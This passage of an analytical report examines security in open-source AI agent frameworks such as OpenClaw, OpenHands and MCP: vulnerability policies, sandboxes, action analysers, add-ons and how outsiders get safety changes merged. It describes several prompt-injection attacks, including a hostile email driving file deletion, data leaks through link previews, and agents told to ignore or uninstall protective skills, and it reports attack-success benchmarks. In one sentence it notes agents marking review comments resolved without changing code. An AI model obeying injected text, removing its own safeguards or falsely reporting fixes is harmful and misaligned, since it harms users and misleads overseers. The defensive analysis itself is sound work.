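A report can also be wrong about security and still describe a real bug. One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits said that AI-written reports from other sources were usually right that a bug existed but "almost always wrong about the security model". The comment is weak evidence because Trail of Bits chose it for a page promoting its own work. Still, it gives maintainers a reason to move some rejected reports to the ordinary bug list.

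OpenClaw could resolve much of the uncertainty by letting outside experts read a random sample of rejected reports under a confidentiality agreement. If they judged 10 out of 100 to be valid, the 95% confidence interval for the share wrongly rejected would be about 4% to 16%, or between 30 and 120 of the 746 rejected reports.

### Should prompt injection count as a vulnerability?

A shorter and apparently earlier version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* excluded all prompt injection. The longer version excludes it only when the attack crosses no other boundary. Snyk, a security firm that keeps a vulnerability database, lists an OpenClaw case that did cross one. Hostile text could lead the model to change settings that only the owner should control.

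The maintainers assume that attackers can manipulate the model, so they rely on the controls around it. This makes sense for a list of vulnerabilities, because a maintainer can fix a faulty permission check, but an attacker can reword any text that a filter blocks.

Security researchers object that this leaves out the attacks most specific to agents. Endor Labs, which reported several OpenClaw flaws in February, argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* that developers should treat a model's output as a possible source of attack and check it at every layer. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack methods, warns in *OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) that agent systems can be attacked in ways that traditional security models do not cover.

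The exclusion causes the most trouble when the default protections are weak. If the sandbox is off and commands run without approval, a hostile email can get the agent to delete files without crossing a security boundary, so the attack doesn't count as a vulnerability. On a stricter installation, the same email would have to get past the sandbox, and the attack would count. Under this rule, a project could have fewer vulnerabilities by promising less protection.

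The number of valid reports is therefore a poor measure of how safe users are. A project can reasonably exclude pure prompt injection from its vulnerability list if it measures the problem another way, for example by publishing how often a standard set of attacks succeeds against each release's default settings.

In December 2025, LangChain dealt with a vulnerability that combined prompt injection, a programming flaw and a risky default. Yarden Porat, a researcher at the security firm Cyata, found that LangChain's functions for saving data did not properly distinguish the library's own objects from ordinary data carrying the same marker. An attacker could use prompt injection to make a model produce data with that marker. When an application saved and reloaded the data, LangChain could treat it as a trusted object and, in some applications, reveal passwords or access keys.

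The maintainers fixed the saving functions and changed a default, so that loading saved data no longer read secrets from the program's environment unless the developer enabled it. Porat could get the default changed through a vulnerability report because the default was one step in a working attack. A researcher concerned about another default should check whether it is also a step in a working attack.

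### Settings that are meant to be dangerous

OpenClaw has settings whose names begin with "dangerous" or "dangerously". Its maintainers regard them as deliberate overrides for emergencies and reject reports that show only that these settings weaken security. The names are a clear warning, and removing the settings would leave some owners unable to repair a broken installation.

People do not always understand the settings they choose, so a setting that thousands of them get wrong is a safety problem even if they all chose it themselves. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* counts more than 135,000 installations reachable from the internet, many with safeguards turned off, and argues that poor configuration is often at least as large a risk as faulty code. The count does not show how many owners were harmed, and CertiK has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security services.

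Combinations of settings are the hardest to classify. In *eight critical bugs one day*, the blogger oolong-tea-2026 describes two settings that OpenClaw allowed separately. One turned off the login, and the other shared the gateway over a network. With both on, anyone on that network could potentially control the agent. An owner might understand each setting and still not foresee this, so the framework should refuse to start when both are on. The blogger says each of the eight reports included a fix and explained how it fitted OpenClaw's policy.

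### Three ways to work with a project

Jamieson O'Reilly, an Australian security tester, began as a public critic of OpenClaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he published reports on control servers that owners had left open to the internet. He also uploaded a harmless demonstration of a skill with a hidden back door and inflated its popularity. Many users then downloaded it. He later became the project's security adviser. His duties include threat modelling, reviewing critical code and setting up the process for handling reports.

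The policy now excludes exposed servers, so O'Reilly might have achieved less by reporting privately. Publicity drew attention to problems outside the code. His skill experiment is a poor model, however, because it used real people who had not consented. A researcher could have made the same point with volunteers or test accounts.

The security company AISLE sent OpenClaw private reports and fixes. Fort writes in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that the company's AI system found 15 of the 73 flaws OpenClaw had disclosed by mid-February 2026. One was rated critical, nine high and five moderate. Most let someone bypass a check on who could reach the agent or what it could run.

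The critical flaw was in the phone call extension, which compared the end of the caller's number with the numbers on the owner's list. It also accepted callers with no number and treated the missing number as an empty string. Every number ends with an empty string, so an anonymous caller matched the list and could reach the agent's tools.

Fort is a co-founder of AISLE, which sells this kind of analysis, and his article does not report how many of the system's findings were false alarms. The 15 published advisories show that the maintainers accepted those findings, but they are weaker evidence of how much of the problem AISLE had found, since the total had grown to 470 by mid-April.

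In June 2026, Trail of Bits and OpenAI launched a programme to find and fix flaws in open-source software. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers first ask a project's maintainers where they want help. The engineers then search the code with OpenAI's models, reproduce each finding, compare it with the project's threat model and correct its severity before reporting it. They also write patches and tests, but the maintainers decide what to release and when to publish.

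The OpenClaw audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's own account. Two were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. As of versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, OpenClaw had fixed everything that needed action.

A public list kept by Trail of Bits supports part of this. In late October 2026 it showed at least 16 OpenClaw findings, of which nine were medium, four low and three for information only. It therefore confirms neither the total of 24 nor the two high-severity flaws, which may be missing from the list. The titles do fit the recurring causes that the summary gives:

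- Permissions got lost between steps. When OpenClaw generated a file name for a session, it could run tools that the person making the request had no right to use.
- One thing had several names, or two things shared one. On the chat service Matrix, different accounts could share permissions because OpenClaw ignored capital letters.
- OpenClaw checked one item and used another. An unchecked file could go out over Telegram behind the name of a valid attachment.
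- Old permissions stayed in force. Existing agents could keep reading the memory after the owner had turned it off.

None of the 16 titles is about an agent misunderstanding its user, so the audit provides little evidence about that risk. Trail of Bits is a separate company, but it runs the programme with OpenAI, which employs Steinberger, so the audit was only partly independent.

Even this programme finds flaws faster than it can fix them. By early November 2026, it had reported 2,055 possible issues in 72 codebases, and projects had accepted patches for 472 of them. About two-thirds of the issues had no patch yet. The total includes some reports that maintainers later closed.

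## Getting a safety change merged and keeping it there

If a researcher wants OpenClaw to ask for confirmation before it permanently deletes anything, a maintainer has to agree that the change is worth making. Someone has to review the code, and the maintainers have to decide whether every user should get it. After that, somebody has to keep it working through about three releases a week. The work can stall at any stage, even if nobody rejects it.

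### Which projects take outside code

It helps to check first whether a project accepts outside code, because the policy can change within months. In August 2025, the guide for contributors to Codex CLI, OpenAI's *Contributing* (2025), still gave priority to outside fixes for bugs and security problems. By February 2026, a new version, OpenAI's *Contributing* (2026), accepted code by invitation only. To be invited under OpenAI's *Updated contribution guidelines*, a contributor needed a well-understood, high-priority problem and an approach that matched the team's intended solution. By September 2026, Codex took no external code, according to OpenAI's *Contributing*, partly because a good change requires architectural context and knowledge of system-wide constraints.

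Outsiders can still file bug reports, root-cause analyses and feature requests in the issue tracker, which OpenAI's *Open Source* lists as the place to raise issues with any part of Codex. A researcher who does this gives up control of the fix's design and may never learn whether a fix is planned. If staff keep resolving newer issues while a well-documented one gets no reply, work on it has probably stalled.

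The table compares Codex CLI with three other frameworks. Pi is a coding agent with a deliberately small core.

| | Codex CLI, September 2026 | OpenClaw, April 2026 | AutoGPT, May 2026 | Pi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code from outsiders | Not accepted | Small fixes can go straight to a pull request; features need a discussion first | Accepted if it follows the project's template and passes its checks | Contributors need approval beforehand, and the project has closed pull requests automatically |
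| Code written with AI | Does not arise | Welcome if the contributor marks it and states how well they tested it | Accepted, with instructions for agents stored beside the code | Accepted if the contributor understands it |
| Sensible first step | A failure report with an analysis of the cause | A small, tested fix | A question about whether the change fits the roadmap | A request for approval |

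Refusing outside code is a legitimate choice and doesn't necessarily mean a project is careless. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* gives the example of SQLite, a very widely used database that accepts bug reports but no outside code.

### Agreeing on the problem

Under OpenClaw's rules, contributors raise new features in a public discussion or on the project's chat server before anyone writes code. A confirmation prompt before deletion is a feature, so the researcher should post there first, with a reproduction of the loss and the test figures on losses and interruptions. It helps to end the post with a question a maintainer can answer in one line, such as "Would you merge this as an option that is off by default?"

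Steve Ruiz, who founded the drawing tool tldraw, learned why contributors should reach agreement with maintainers before submitting code when he tried to add arrowheads to Excalidraw, another drawing tool. The maintainers closed his first pull request because they wanted an issue first, he writes in *Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026). The hard part turned out to be the design, such as how a user would choose a different arrowhead for each end of a line. After several rounds of discussion, he wrote a new pull request, and they merged it.

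The maintainers may have similar questions about a deletion prompt, such as what counts as permanent, what the prompt shows when a script will delete 3,000 messages, and what happens if the user is asleep. If a contributor settles these points in code without discussing them first, the code will probably need rewriting.

The main obstacle at this stage is whether a change fits the project owners' plans. AutoGPT maintainer Nicholas Tindle told GitHub that the project now rarely gets pull requests that don't work, but it does get working ones that don't fit the roadmap. OpenClaw's published priorities in spring 2026 were stable chat connections, easier setup, skills, and performance, which included the compaction code. A fix that keeps a user's rules through compaction could therefore count as performance work. A prompt to confirm deletions doesn't fit neatly under any of the priorities, so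 it needs stronger evidence.

Friendly comments can make a stalled proposal look like it is progressing. Ten users may support the idea when nobody who can merge the change has replied. After two or three weeks without such a reply, the researcher could contact the maintainer responsible for that part of the code or take the idea to another project.

A large organisation can avoid some of the wait by arranging maintainers' time in advance. Trail of Bits paired its engineers with maintainers for Patch the Planet, and in the first week the teams submitted 64 pull requests and 51 issues across 19 projects. Those figures don't show how many the projects accepted. Few outside researchers can free dozens of engineers for this kind of work.

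### A small change with tests

The first pull request should be as small as possible. For example, it could add an option, off by default, that sends one tool's deletions to OpenClaw's existing approval system. Later pull requests could cover other ways of deleting. The option's name and description should state its limits, because a user who turns on "ask before deleting" will assume that it also covers deletions made through the shell.

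The pull request should include the scripted deletion test described earlier, which a reviewer can run in seconds instead of taking the contributor's word. OpenClaw asks contributors to keep each pull request to one subject, run the full test suite, and explain what changed and why. It also asks those with access to Codex to run its automated review before submitting. AutoGPT blocks changes to its backend unless tests cover at least 80% of the code.

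Some projects also require a contributor agreement, a legal document that sets out the project's rights to the code. AutoGPT closes a pull request if its author hasn't signed within a week, but the author can reopen it after signing. Researchers whose university owns their code may need permission from its lawyers to sign, so it is best to ask before writing anything. AutoGPT also uses the agreement to check that contributors are human, since signing requires logging in through a browser, which agents are still bad at.

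Some projects also have rules on code written with AI. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, looked for such rules in 1,000 of the most-starred active GitHub repositories and found them in 118. They searched each project's contributor guide and any separate AI policy file for terms such as "LLM", then removed false matches by hand.

| Rule | Projects | Share of the 118 |
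|---|---|---|
| Welcomes AI-assisted contributions | 60 | 51% |
| Permits them without encouraging them | 32 | 27% |
| Discourages or forbids them | 26 | 22% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 60 | 51% |
| Requires a person to oversee the contribution | 88 | 74% |

Hora and Robbes found no policy in the other 882 projects, but some of these may keep their rules in places the search didn't cover. AutoGPT, for instance, puts many of its rules in instruction files for agents and in its pull request template. Hora and Robbes recorded what the policies require, but not whether maintainers enforce them.

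Agent frameworks generally allow AI-written code, but their disclosure rules differ. OpenClaw asks contributors to disclose AI use. Goose's policy doesn't ask them to mention it, since "it would be odd if you had not" used AI when contributing to an agent. PicoClaw, another open-source agent, requires contributors to choose one of three levels of AI involvement, from fully AI-generated to mostly human-written. LlamaIndex holds a human developer accountable for every change. Researchers lose little by disclosing AI use even where the rules don't require it, and they should be able to explain every line without the model's help.

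A stalled pull request is easy to recognise at this stage because an automatic check has failed and nobody has fixed it, the contributor agreement is unsigned, or other people's changes have created conflicts that must be resolved before merging.

### Getting through review

OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that they faced thousands of pull requests and issues. Some contributors had several hundred pull requests each, produced by automated systems that searched the project for things to fix. In the one-day report from May 2026, new pull requests outnumbered merged ones by 66. If that day was typical, the queue would grow by about 2,000 a month unless the maintainers also closed 66 pull requests a day without merging them.

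The maintainers respond partly by treating a pull request as a description of what someone wants, which Steinberger calls a "prompt request". If the idea is good but the code is poor, a maintainer may rewrite the code and merge it. Koc said a good proportion of the merged first-time contributions came from non-developers who had used an agent to solve a particular problem. OpenClaw has also moved to limit how many pull requests one contributor may have, according to Hora and Robbes.

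AutoGPT had about 150 open pull requests in May 2026, many of them written by agents. Better documentation didn't help, because the agents didn't look for it. The team put instructions in the folders where agents work and warned that it would close any pull request that ignored the template. Agents began following the template before the team had used the enforcement tool it built.

One section of the template asks for a test plan, and its wording is meant to make an agent load instructions for starting the application and trying the change. Another rule requires each reply to a reviewer's comment to link to the commit that fixed the problem, because agents had marked comments as resolved without changing the code.

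Ruiz took the opposite course. In January 2026 tldraw, which is not an agent framework, announced that it would automatically close outside pull requests. He was partly to blame for some of the bad ones, because he had been using an AI tool to turn hasty notes into detailed bug reports, and a few described bugs that didn't exist. Contributors' agents then wrote fixes for these bugs. The fixes looked professional and passed the tests, so he had to understand the problem himself to see that they were useless.

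He concludes that outside code now probably does a project more harm than good, and that outsiders should offer reports and discussion instead. Tindle is more welcoming and describes agent-written contributions as "somebody else paying for your compute". But he points out that whoever merges a change has to maintain it forever, and he will sometimes close a pull request, build the fix himself and credit the contributor as a co-author. A safety researcher can be happy with that outcome, since users get the protection either way. For both men, knowing which change is worth making is the scarce resource, so the tests of losses and interruptions may be worth more to a project than the code that comes with them.

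Whether anyone reads those tests depends partly on trust. Koc said Steinberger ignored him at first, so he got Steinberger's attention by working on security. Brad Groux, who knew Microsoft's products, looked for a missing connection to Microsoft Teams. Val Alexander started by answering questions in the project's voice chat. All three found work the project needed and kept doing it.

A record of accepted work is weaker evidence of that kind of commitment than it used to be. The people who copied others' pull requests at OpenClaw, for example, wanted its badges for merged work. In February 2026 the security firm Socket described a GitHub account run by an AI agent that had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories. Some well-known projects merged its work. Even if every change was useful, an attacker could build a reputation the same way. In the attack on the compression library xz, discovered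 in 2024, someone made helpful contributions for more than two years before adding a back door. An agent could do much of that work in a few weeks and in many projects at once.

Maintainers now look for evidence that is harder to produce in bulk. Steinberger wants to see screenshots showing that contributors tested the feature, and their conversation with their agent, which shows whether they thought about it. Pi's maintainers must approve a contributor before they consider the code. Hora and Robbes warn that such limits may put off legitimate contributors, though nobody seems to have measured how many. A newcomer proposing a safety change can rely less on reputation by sending a test that fails on the current release, since a maintainer can check it regardless of who wrote it.

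If only bots have commented on a pull request after several weeks, it is probably stuck. OpenClaw expects contributors to resolve the bots' comments themselves, so unanswered comments may be why no person has looked at it. If they are all resolved, it is reasonable to send the responsible maintainer a short message with the test result in the first line. Opening a second pull request for the same change only lengthens the queue.

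### From an option to a default

Once the maintainers merge the option, it protects only the people who find it and turn it on. Making it the default is a separate decision, and the main obstacle is lost convenience. OpenClaw's maintainers, who have already received complaints about tighter file limits, will want to know how often the new prompt interrupts harmless work.

With the option available, the researcher could find out by asking 50 volunteers to leave it on for a month and recording how many prompts they saw, how many deletions they refused and how many people turned it off. The researcher could also ask the maintainers, when they merge the option, what result would persuade them to make it the default. If several releases go by and nobody has named a condition, the proposal has stalled, even though the code is in the product.

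A narrow default is easier to defend than a broad one. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, has a mode in which it carries out almost every action without asking. Barbaste and colleagues found that this mode still blocks twelve command patterns, including those that wipe the disk or delete the whole file system. Few users will miss those commands. For OpenClaw, a first default might apply only when an agent is about to delete more than 100 items that the user can't restore. It would not have applied to the single lost contract in the inbox example, but it might have caught the mass deletion that Summer Yue described.

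Some maintainers reject a safety feature on principle. Pi has no sandbox, so its built-in tools run with all the user's permissions. Its security documentation argues that a partial sandbox inside the same program as the agent "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The documentation also treats prompt injection through project files as something Pi can't prevent. Pi asks whether to trust a folder before loading extensions and settings from it, but warns that this is not a sandbox. People who want isolation can add it through an extension.

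This standing policy applies to every such proposal, including future ones. The argument for it has some force, because users can overestimate even a real sandbox, as with Codex's and email, and false confidence could lead them to take more risks. But the argument concerns a partial sandbox inside the program, and it is weaker against one that the operating system enforces, such as Codex's. The policy also leaves people who install nothing extra with no isolation.

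The amount of code required may also matter, although it isn't Pi's stated reason. Barbaste and colleagues found that building sandboxing into a framework takes many thousands of lines, which is a lot for a project meant to have a small core. A researcher who still wanted to change Pi's policy would have to propose isolation enforced by the operating system, state exactly what it doesn't cover, and explain who would maintain it. Without those answers, the pull request would probably fail even if the code was good.

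### Invariant's analyser in OpenHands

OpenHands once included a safety analyser built by Invariant Labs, a Swiss security start-up, but a later rewrite removed it. The analyser checked an agent's actions against written rules and was the only one listed in the early guide. The feature's documentation doesn't make clear who proposed adding it to OpenHands.

The rules could cover a sequence of actions. One example from Invariant Labs forbids an agent that has read an email from sending a message with link previews turned on. The chat service fetches a link's address to make the preview, so hostile text in the email could leak private data by getting the agent to put it in that address. A check that looks at one tool call at a time would miss this because each action is harmless alone. The analyser searches the record of the run for an earlier result and a later call that together meet the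 rule's conditions. If it finds a match, the framework can block the call or ask the user.

According to OpenHands's early security guide, its analyser looked for leaked passwords and keys, dangerous shell commands and security flaws in Python code. It gave each action a risk level, and OpenHands asked the user to confirm the risky ones. For agents that browsed the web, the analyser could also check whether the user's task was appropriate and whether the text the agents typed into pages was harmful.

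The analyser was off by default. A user had to choose it from a menu, or edit a configuration file to name it and turn on confirmation. Even then, the browsing checks stayed off unless the user changed a setting in the code and supplied a language model. The analyser also ran as a separate program, from a container image that Invariant Labs hosted, so OpenHands depended on the company to keep that image available. There are no public figures for how many people used the analyser, but because it took so many steps to set up, it probably had few users to complain when it disappeared.

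The OpenHands team rebuilt the agent in 2025. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg et al., 2025) explains that the old version had grown into a single tangled codebase with more than 140 configuration fields. The new version still used an analyser to rate each action, but moved the decision about when to ask the user into a separate policy. The built-in analyser now relied on the agent's own model to rate the risk of each call, so hostile text that fooled the model into making a dangerous call could also lead it to rate that call as safe.

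Barbaste and colleagues confirmed from the source code that Invariant's analyser was gone by July 2026. The published account of the redesign doesn't mention the removal. One plausible reason is that the analyser needed its own container, while the new version runs the agent and its tools in one process by default. Snyk had also bought Invariant Labs in June 2025, which may have left nobody with a reason to port the analyser.

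OpenHands has since restored some checks that don't depend on a model's judgement. Its *Security & Action Confirmation* describes one analyser that searches for known dangerous commands and another that searches for dangerous combinations, such as downloading a file and running it straight away. A third takes the highest risk level any of the others reports. These rules check one action at a time, so they couldn't express Invariant's rule about email and link previews.

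Another security company, Gray Swan, offers an analyser that considers earlier steps by sending recent messages to the company's own service. The analyser adds an outside dependency to OpenHands, though Gray Swan has a commercial reason to keep the connection working.

Developers still have to set up the newer analysers. Adding one doesn't change when the agent asks for approval unless they also set a confirmation policy. An application that calls a tool directly, instead of through the agent's conversation, skips both the analyser and the confirmation policy.

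The rewrite also made the sandbox optional, which is a more important change of default. The old OpenHands ran every tool call inside a container, while the new one runs the agent directly on the user's machine unless a developer chooses otherwise. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues give several reasons. The agent and its sandbox were separate processes, and when one crashed, the other could keep running and corrupt the session. Developers who wanted to run tools locally had to write duplicate code, and MCP is designed for agents that can reach local files and passwords.

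They support the redesign with a 15-day comparison on their live service, in which failures caused by the system fell from 78 to 30 per 1,000 conversations. Most of the failures that disappeared came from communication between the agent and a separate sandbox. This is good evidence for running the agent and its tools together, but both can run inside one container, so it doesn't show that the sandbox had to become optional. The comparison didn't measure how often agents damaged users' files.

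An outsider who wanted to keep the old default would have needed to join the redesign early, because by the time a new version is ready for release, its developers have built it around choices like this one.

### Looking after the change

The OpenHands rewrite kept the idea of rating each action but dropped the code that depended on another company's container. Although this is only one example, it suggests that the idea behind a safeguard is more likely to survive a rewrite than code with outside dependencies. A researcher can improve a safeguard's chances by giving it few dependencies and writing a test based on the behaviour users need rather than how the current code works. For example, "The agent can't delete a message until the user approves" would still make sense as a test after a complete redesign.

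Where the test runs also matters. OpenHands runs quick tests with a fake model on every code change. Tests with real models run daily and cost $0.50 to $3 per run. Large benchmarks cost $100 to $1,000, and the team runs them only on request. A deletion test belongs with the quick tests. If it exists only in a benchmark, weeks could pass before anyone noticed that the protection had stopped working.

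Another practice worth copying comes from Codex, whose permission rules can include examples of commands that should and shouldn't match. Codex checks these examples whenever it loads the rules, so an edit that makes a rule contradict them causes an error at once. OpenHands also keeps a test that is expected to fail for now, because its pattern analysers don't scan text beyond the first 30,000 characters of a field. If a later change fixes this weakness, the test will pass unexpectedly and alert the developers.

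Small changes can break a safeguard too. Between April and July 2026, Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, renamed the setting that skips approvals from "auto_approve" to "bypass_tool_permissions". The new name is a clearer warning, but a script that checked for the old name to flag risky settings could silently stop working. The researcher should do a fresh install of each release that changes anything about permissions and try the deletion again.

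Few academic researchers have much incentive to maintain a safety change. A published paper counts towards a job or a grant, but two years of fixing an approval prompt may not. The student who wrote the code also often leaves. Academic contributions can burden the project too. Researchers added many benchmarks to the old OpenHands, and the extra software these required caused version conflicts and made the main application harder to deploy. The benchmarks now have their own repository.

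A researcher planning a safety change should therefore decide who will maintain it before opening the first pull request, and include the maintenance time in any grant application. A few hours a month may be enough for one option and its tests. If nobody can commit to that, it may be better to give the maintainers the evidence and the failing test and let them write the code.

A safety change is most likely to last if someone who cares about it becomes a maintainer. OpenClaw adds maintainers slowly and asks applicants for links to their earlier pull requests and an honest estimate of how much time they can commit. It welcomes AI-written code but requires a person to write the application.

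## Working through plugins, standards, funders and law

A researcher who can't change a framework's own code can still try to protect its users by publishing an add-on, proposing a change to a standard the framework follows, helping the maintainers find funding, or using the law. These routes differ greatly in what they can enforce.

### Add-ons for OpenClaw

SecureClaw, made by the security company Adversa AI, comes as both a plugin, which runs as code, and a skill, which adds instructions to the model's context. According to Adversa AI's *SecureClaw*, the plugin restricts who can connect to the gateway, tightens file permissions, searches for exposed passwords and watches for changes to the settings. The skill contains 15 rules and some scripts for the agent to run. ClawHub's *SecureClaw*, the add-on's entry in OpenClaw's skill registry, lists the rules in full. One requires the agent to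 show the user any destructive command, explain whether it is reversible, and wait for approval.

The inbox user wants exactly that rule, but the model can fail to follow it, like any rule in a prompt. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's co-founder, makes a similar point about rival products in Help Net Security's *SecureClaw*. He says an attacker can tell an agent to ignore a skill, and models lose track of early instructions in a long context. He proposes combining the skill with the plugin. However, none of the plugin controls Adversa AI lists checks a tool call before it runs, so the plugin doesn't seem to enforce this rule. If the model doesn't ask, OpenClaw's defaults let the deletion go ahead. SecureClaw's "kill switch" is also a rule, telling the agent to stop if a certain file exists, so it works only if the model checks for the file and obeys.

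A researcher could write a plugin that does enforce the rule, because OpenClaw lets plugins block a tool call just before it runs. The plugin would have to cover the shell as well as the mail tool, and its author would have to keep it working through OpenClaw's frequent releases. Users would also have to trust the author as much as they trust OpenClaw, since a plugin runs inside the gateway with all the gateway's privileges.

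Even a skill can have lasting effects. SecureClaw's hardening script adds rules to SOUL.md, a file that shapes the agent's behaviour, and the uninstaller doesn't remove them. In April 2026 the registry's automated scan marked the skill "Suspicious", partly for this reason. The scan's warnings are often wrong. OpenClaw's founder wrote that his team had closed more than 700 moderation issues on the registry in a month, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills had been wrongly flagged. The registry listed 1,900 downloads of SecureClaw's skill but apparently only seven current installations. That count leaves out people who installed the plugin another way, but publishing an add-on doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it.

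Adversa AI advertises coverage of every known OpenClaw incident, though it also states that nobody has solved prompt injection. Such claims need independent tests, but the only published test of SecureClaw seems to come from the makers of a competing add-on. *ClawKeeper* (2026) tested SecureClaw on 20 cases in each of three categories it supports. SecureClaw succeeded in 55% of cases involving leaked credentials, 65% involving tampered settings and 50% that required detecting weaknesses. With only 20 cases, a result of 55% is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%. The researchers also chose the cases themselves, and their own product scored 85% to 90% on them. They reported no results for OpenClaw without an add-on, so their test can't show how much SecureClaw helped.

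### NemoClaw and OpenShell

*ClawKeeper* points out that an attacker may be able to make an agent uninstall its own protective add-on. NVIDIA's NemoClaw avoids this by running OpenClaw inside OpenShell, which enforces its rules from outside the agent. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, OpenShell blocks every outgoing connection unless its policy lists the address. The policy can also restrict which programs use an address and what kinds of request they send.

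For MCP connections, the rules can name individual tools. If a user forbade a mail server's delete tool, the agent could not call it through that connection, however the model interpreted the request. Blocking deletion through an ordinary web interface takes more care. A rule against "DELETE" requests, for example, would miss Gmail's bulk deletion, which uses "POST".

OpenShell is less suited to a rule like "ask me before each deletion". It asks the user when the agent tries to reach an unlisted address, but each approval lasts until the user rebuilds the sandbox. The "Personal" setting removes most of the network protection by letting any program in the sandbox reach almost any address through the two standard web ports. NVIDIA recommends it only for trusted work with trusted data.

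NVIDIA claims on a product page that the model's output cannot influence OpenShell's enforcement. Even if that is right, the policy OpenShell enforces may allow something harmful. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that NemoClaw doesn't separate instructions from data or track information as it passes between tools. Pearl (2026), in *Thinking Outside The Box*, reports research by the security firm Lasso in which the sandbox alone did not prevent data theft.

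In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested OpenShell in 80 runs, 12 of which they could not score. With a strict policy, OpenShell stopped the leaks that an earlier check had missed, but it also blocked legitimate uploads. When a program outside the sandbox sent approved requests for the agent, the uploads worked again, but secrets also leaked in some attacks. The program had checked each request's destination but had not adequately checked its contents. The experiment used only one small model and eight tasks, so it can't establish how well OpenShell works in general.

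The largest test of NemoClaw is hard to interpret for a different reason. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, ran 406 attack tasks with five models on each of three systems. One of them, SeClaw, is a reduced version of OpenClaw with added defences.

| Average attack success | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
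| All attacks | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |
| Malicious plugin inside a skill | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The small difference between OpenClaw and NemoClaw could easily be due to chance. Niu and colleagues describe NemoClaw as adding only process separation, so their setup may not have used OpenShell's network policy. They also simulated Google's services on the same machine, which left that policy little to block. They used versions from March 2026, and one of the researchers lists an NVIDIA affiliation.

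SeClaw stopped the malicious plugins by refusing to load any plugin that came inside a skill, so users can no longer load plugins that way. Its benefits also depended on the model. Attack success fell from 70% to 22% with GPT-5.4 but hardly changed with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Getting a change into MCP

A change to MCP can affect many frameworks at once. The project opened a formal route for outsiders in July 2025, when the Model Context Protocol blog announced that anyone could submit a "Specification Enhancement Proposal". Proposals began as GitHub issues, and in November 2025 the Model Context Protocol project moved them to pull requests. The Model Context Protocol guidelines now set out roughly these steps:

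1. The author finds a working group that covers the subject and asks it to sponsor the idea. If there is none, the author can propose one.
2. Once the group agrees, the proposal becomes a formal draft. Without a sponsor, it can stay open as a pull request but isn't yet in the process.
3. The sponsor submits it for review, and the author may present it to the core maintainers, who accept or reject it.
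4. After acceptance, the author writes the specification text and completes a working implementation. If the change affects behaviour that others can observe, it also needs a test of whether software follows it.

Finding a sponsor is probably the hardest step for a newcomer. Under the Model Context Protocol rules introduced with the pull-request system, core maintainers could close a proposal that had gone six months without a sponsor.

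An earlier security change shows how an outsider's criticism can reach the specification. In April 2025 Aaron Parecki, an identity-standards specialist at Okta, published *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*. OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives a token, a temporary key that it shows to the service. MCP's March 2025 specification called for each tool server to issue its own tokens. Parecki argued that tool servers should only check tokens and leave issuing them to a separate login service, as most companies already do. Others made the same case in the project's public discussions.

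The specification of 18 June 2025 adopted that division, according to its change list (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It also required programs that connect to tool servers to use "resource indicators", to prevent malicious servers from obtaining tokens. A program asking for a token now has to name the server it wants to use. The login service can then issue a token valid only for that server, so a malicious calendar server can't use it to open the user's mailbox, provided the mail server checks which server the token was issued for.

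The whole change took less than three months, but it came before the formal proposal process. A similar change today might take longer, because it would need a sponsor, a working implementation and a place in the next revision. The two latest revisions were eight months apart.

A published standard changes a product only when the product's developers update their software, and a framework can support MCP while ignoring part of the specification. MCP already lets servers label a tool as destructive, for instance, but it leaves the connecting program to decide whether to ask the user. A researcher could propose a stronger confirmation rule as an extension. The July 2026 revision gives extensions a path from experimental to official, with their own repositories and maintainers, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. Both the server and the connecting program would have to support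 the extension, so it wouldn't protect users whose framework lacked it.

Revisions can also break existing safeguards. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions from the protocol. Any safeguard that stored a user's refusal in the session would need to store it elsewhere.

### Guidance from OWASP and NIST

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used advice on software security, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The risks include hijacked goals, misused tools, excessive privileges, unsafe extensions and corrupted memory. For a framework, the advice is to give an agent only the tools and permissions its task needs, isolate the code it runs, check extensions, keep logs and require a person's approval for high-impact actions. The entry on misused tools covers ambiguous instructions as well as attacks, so a researcher can cite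 it in a proposal about deletion.

OWASP does not certify frameworks against its list of ten risks, so Adversa AI's claim that SecureClaw covers all ten is the company's own assessment. The company has matched at least one control to each risk, but that doesn't show that the controls work.

NIST, the American government's standards agency, is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents. In February it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers technical standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. In a separate paper that month, NIST asked how organisations should identify agents, limit their authority and record what they do. NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including agents.

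None of this binds framework developers, and NIST doesn't inspect frameworks for compliance. NIST could still influence them through purchasing, because American federal agencies have to apply its controls to their own systems. Researchers can answer NIST's requests for comment without a maintainer's permission. They would probably help NIST more by reporting a measured failure and proposing a control for it than by giving a general warning.

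### Paying for security work

GitHub launched its Secure Open Source Fund in November 2024 with $1.25 million for 125 projects, or $10,000 each. Maintainers also take a three-week course and get advice from security specialists. The money comes from companies and charities, including Microsoft, Stripe and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation.

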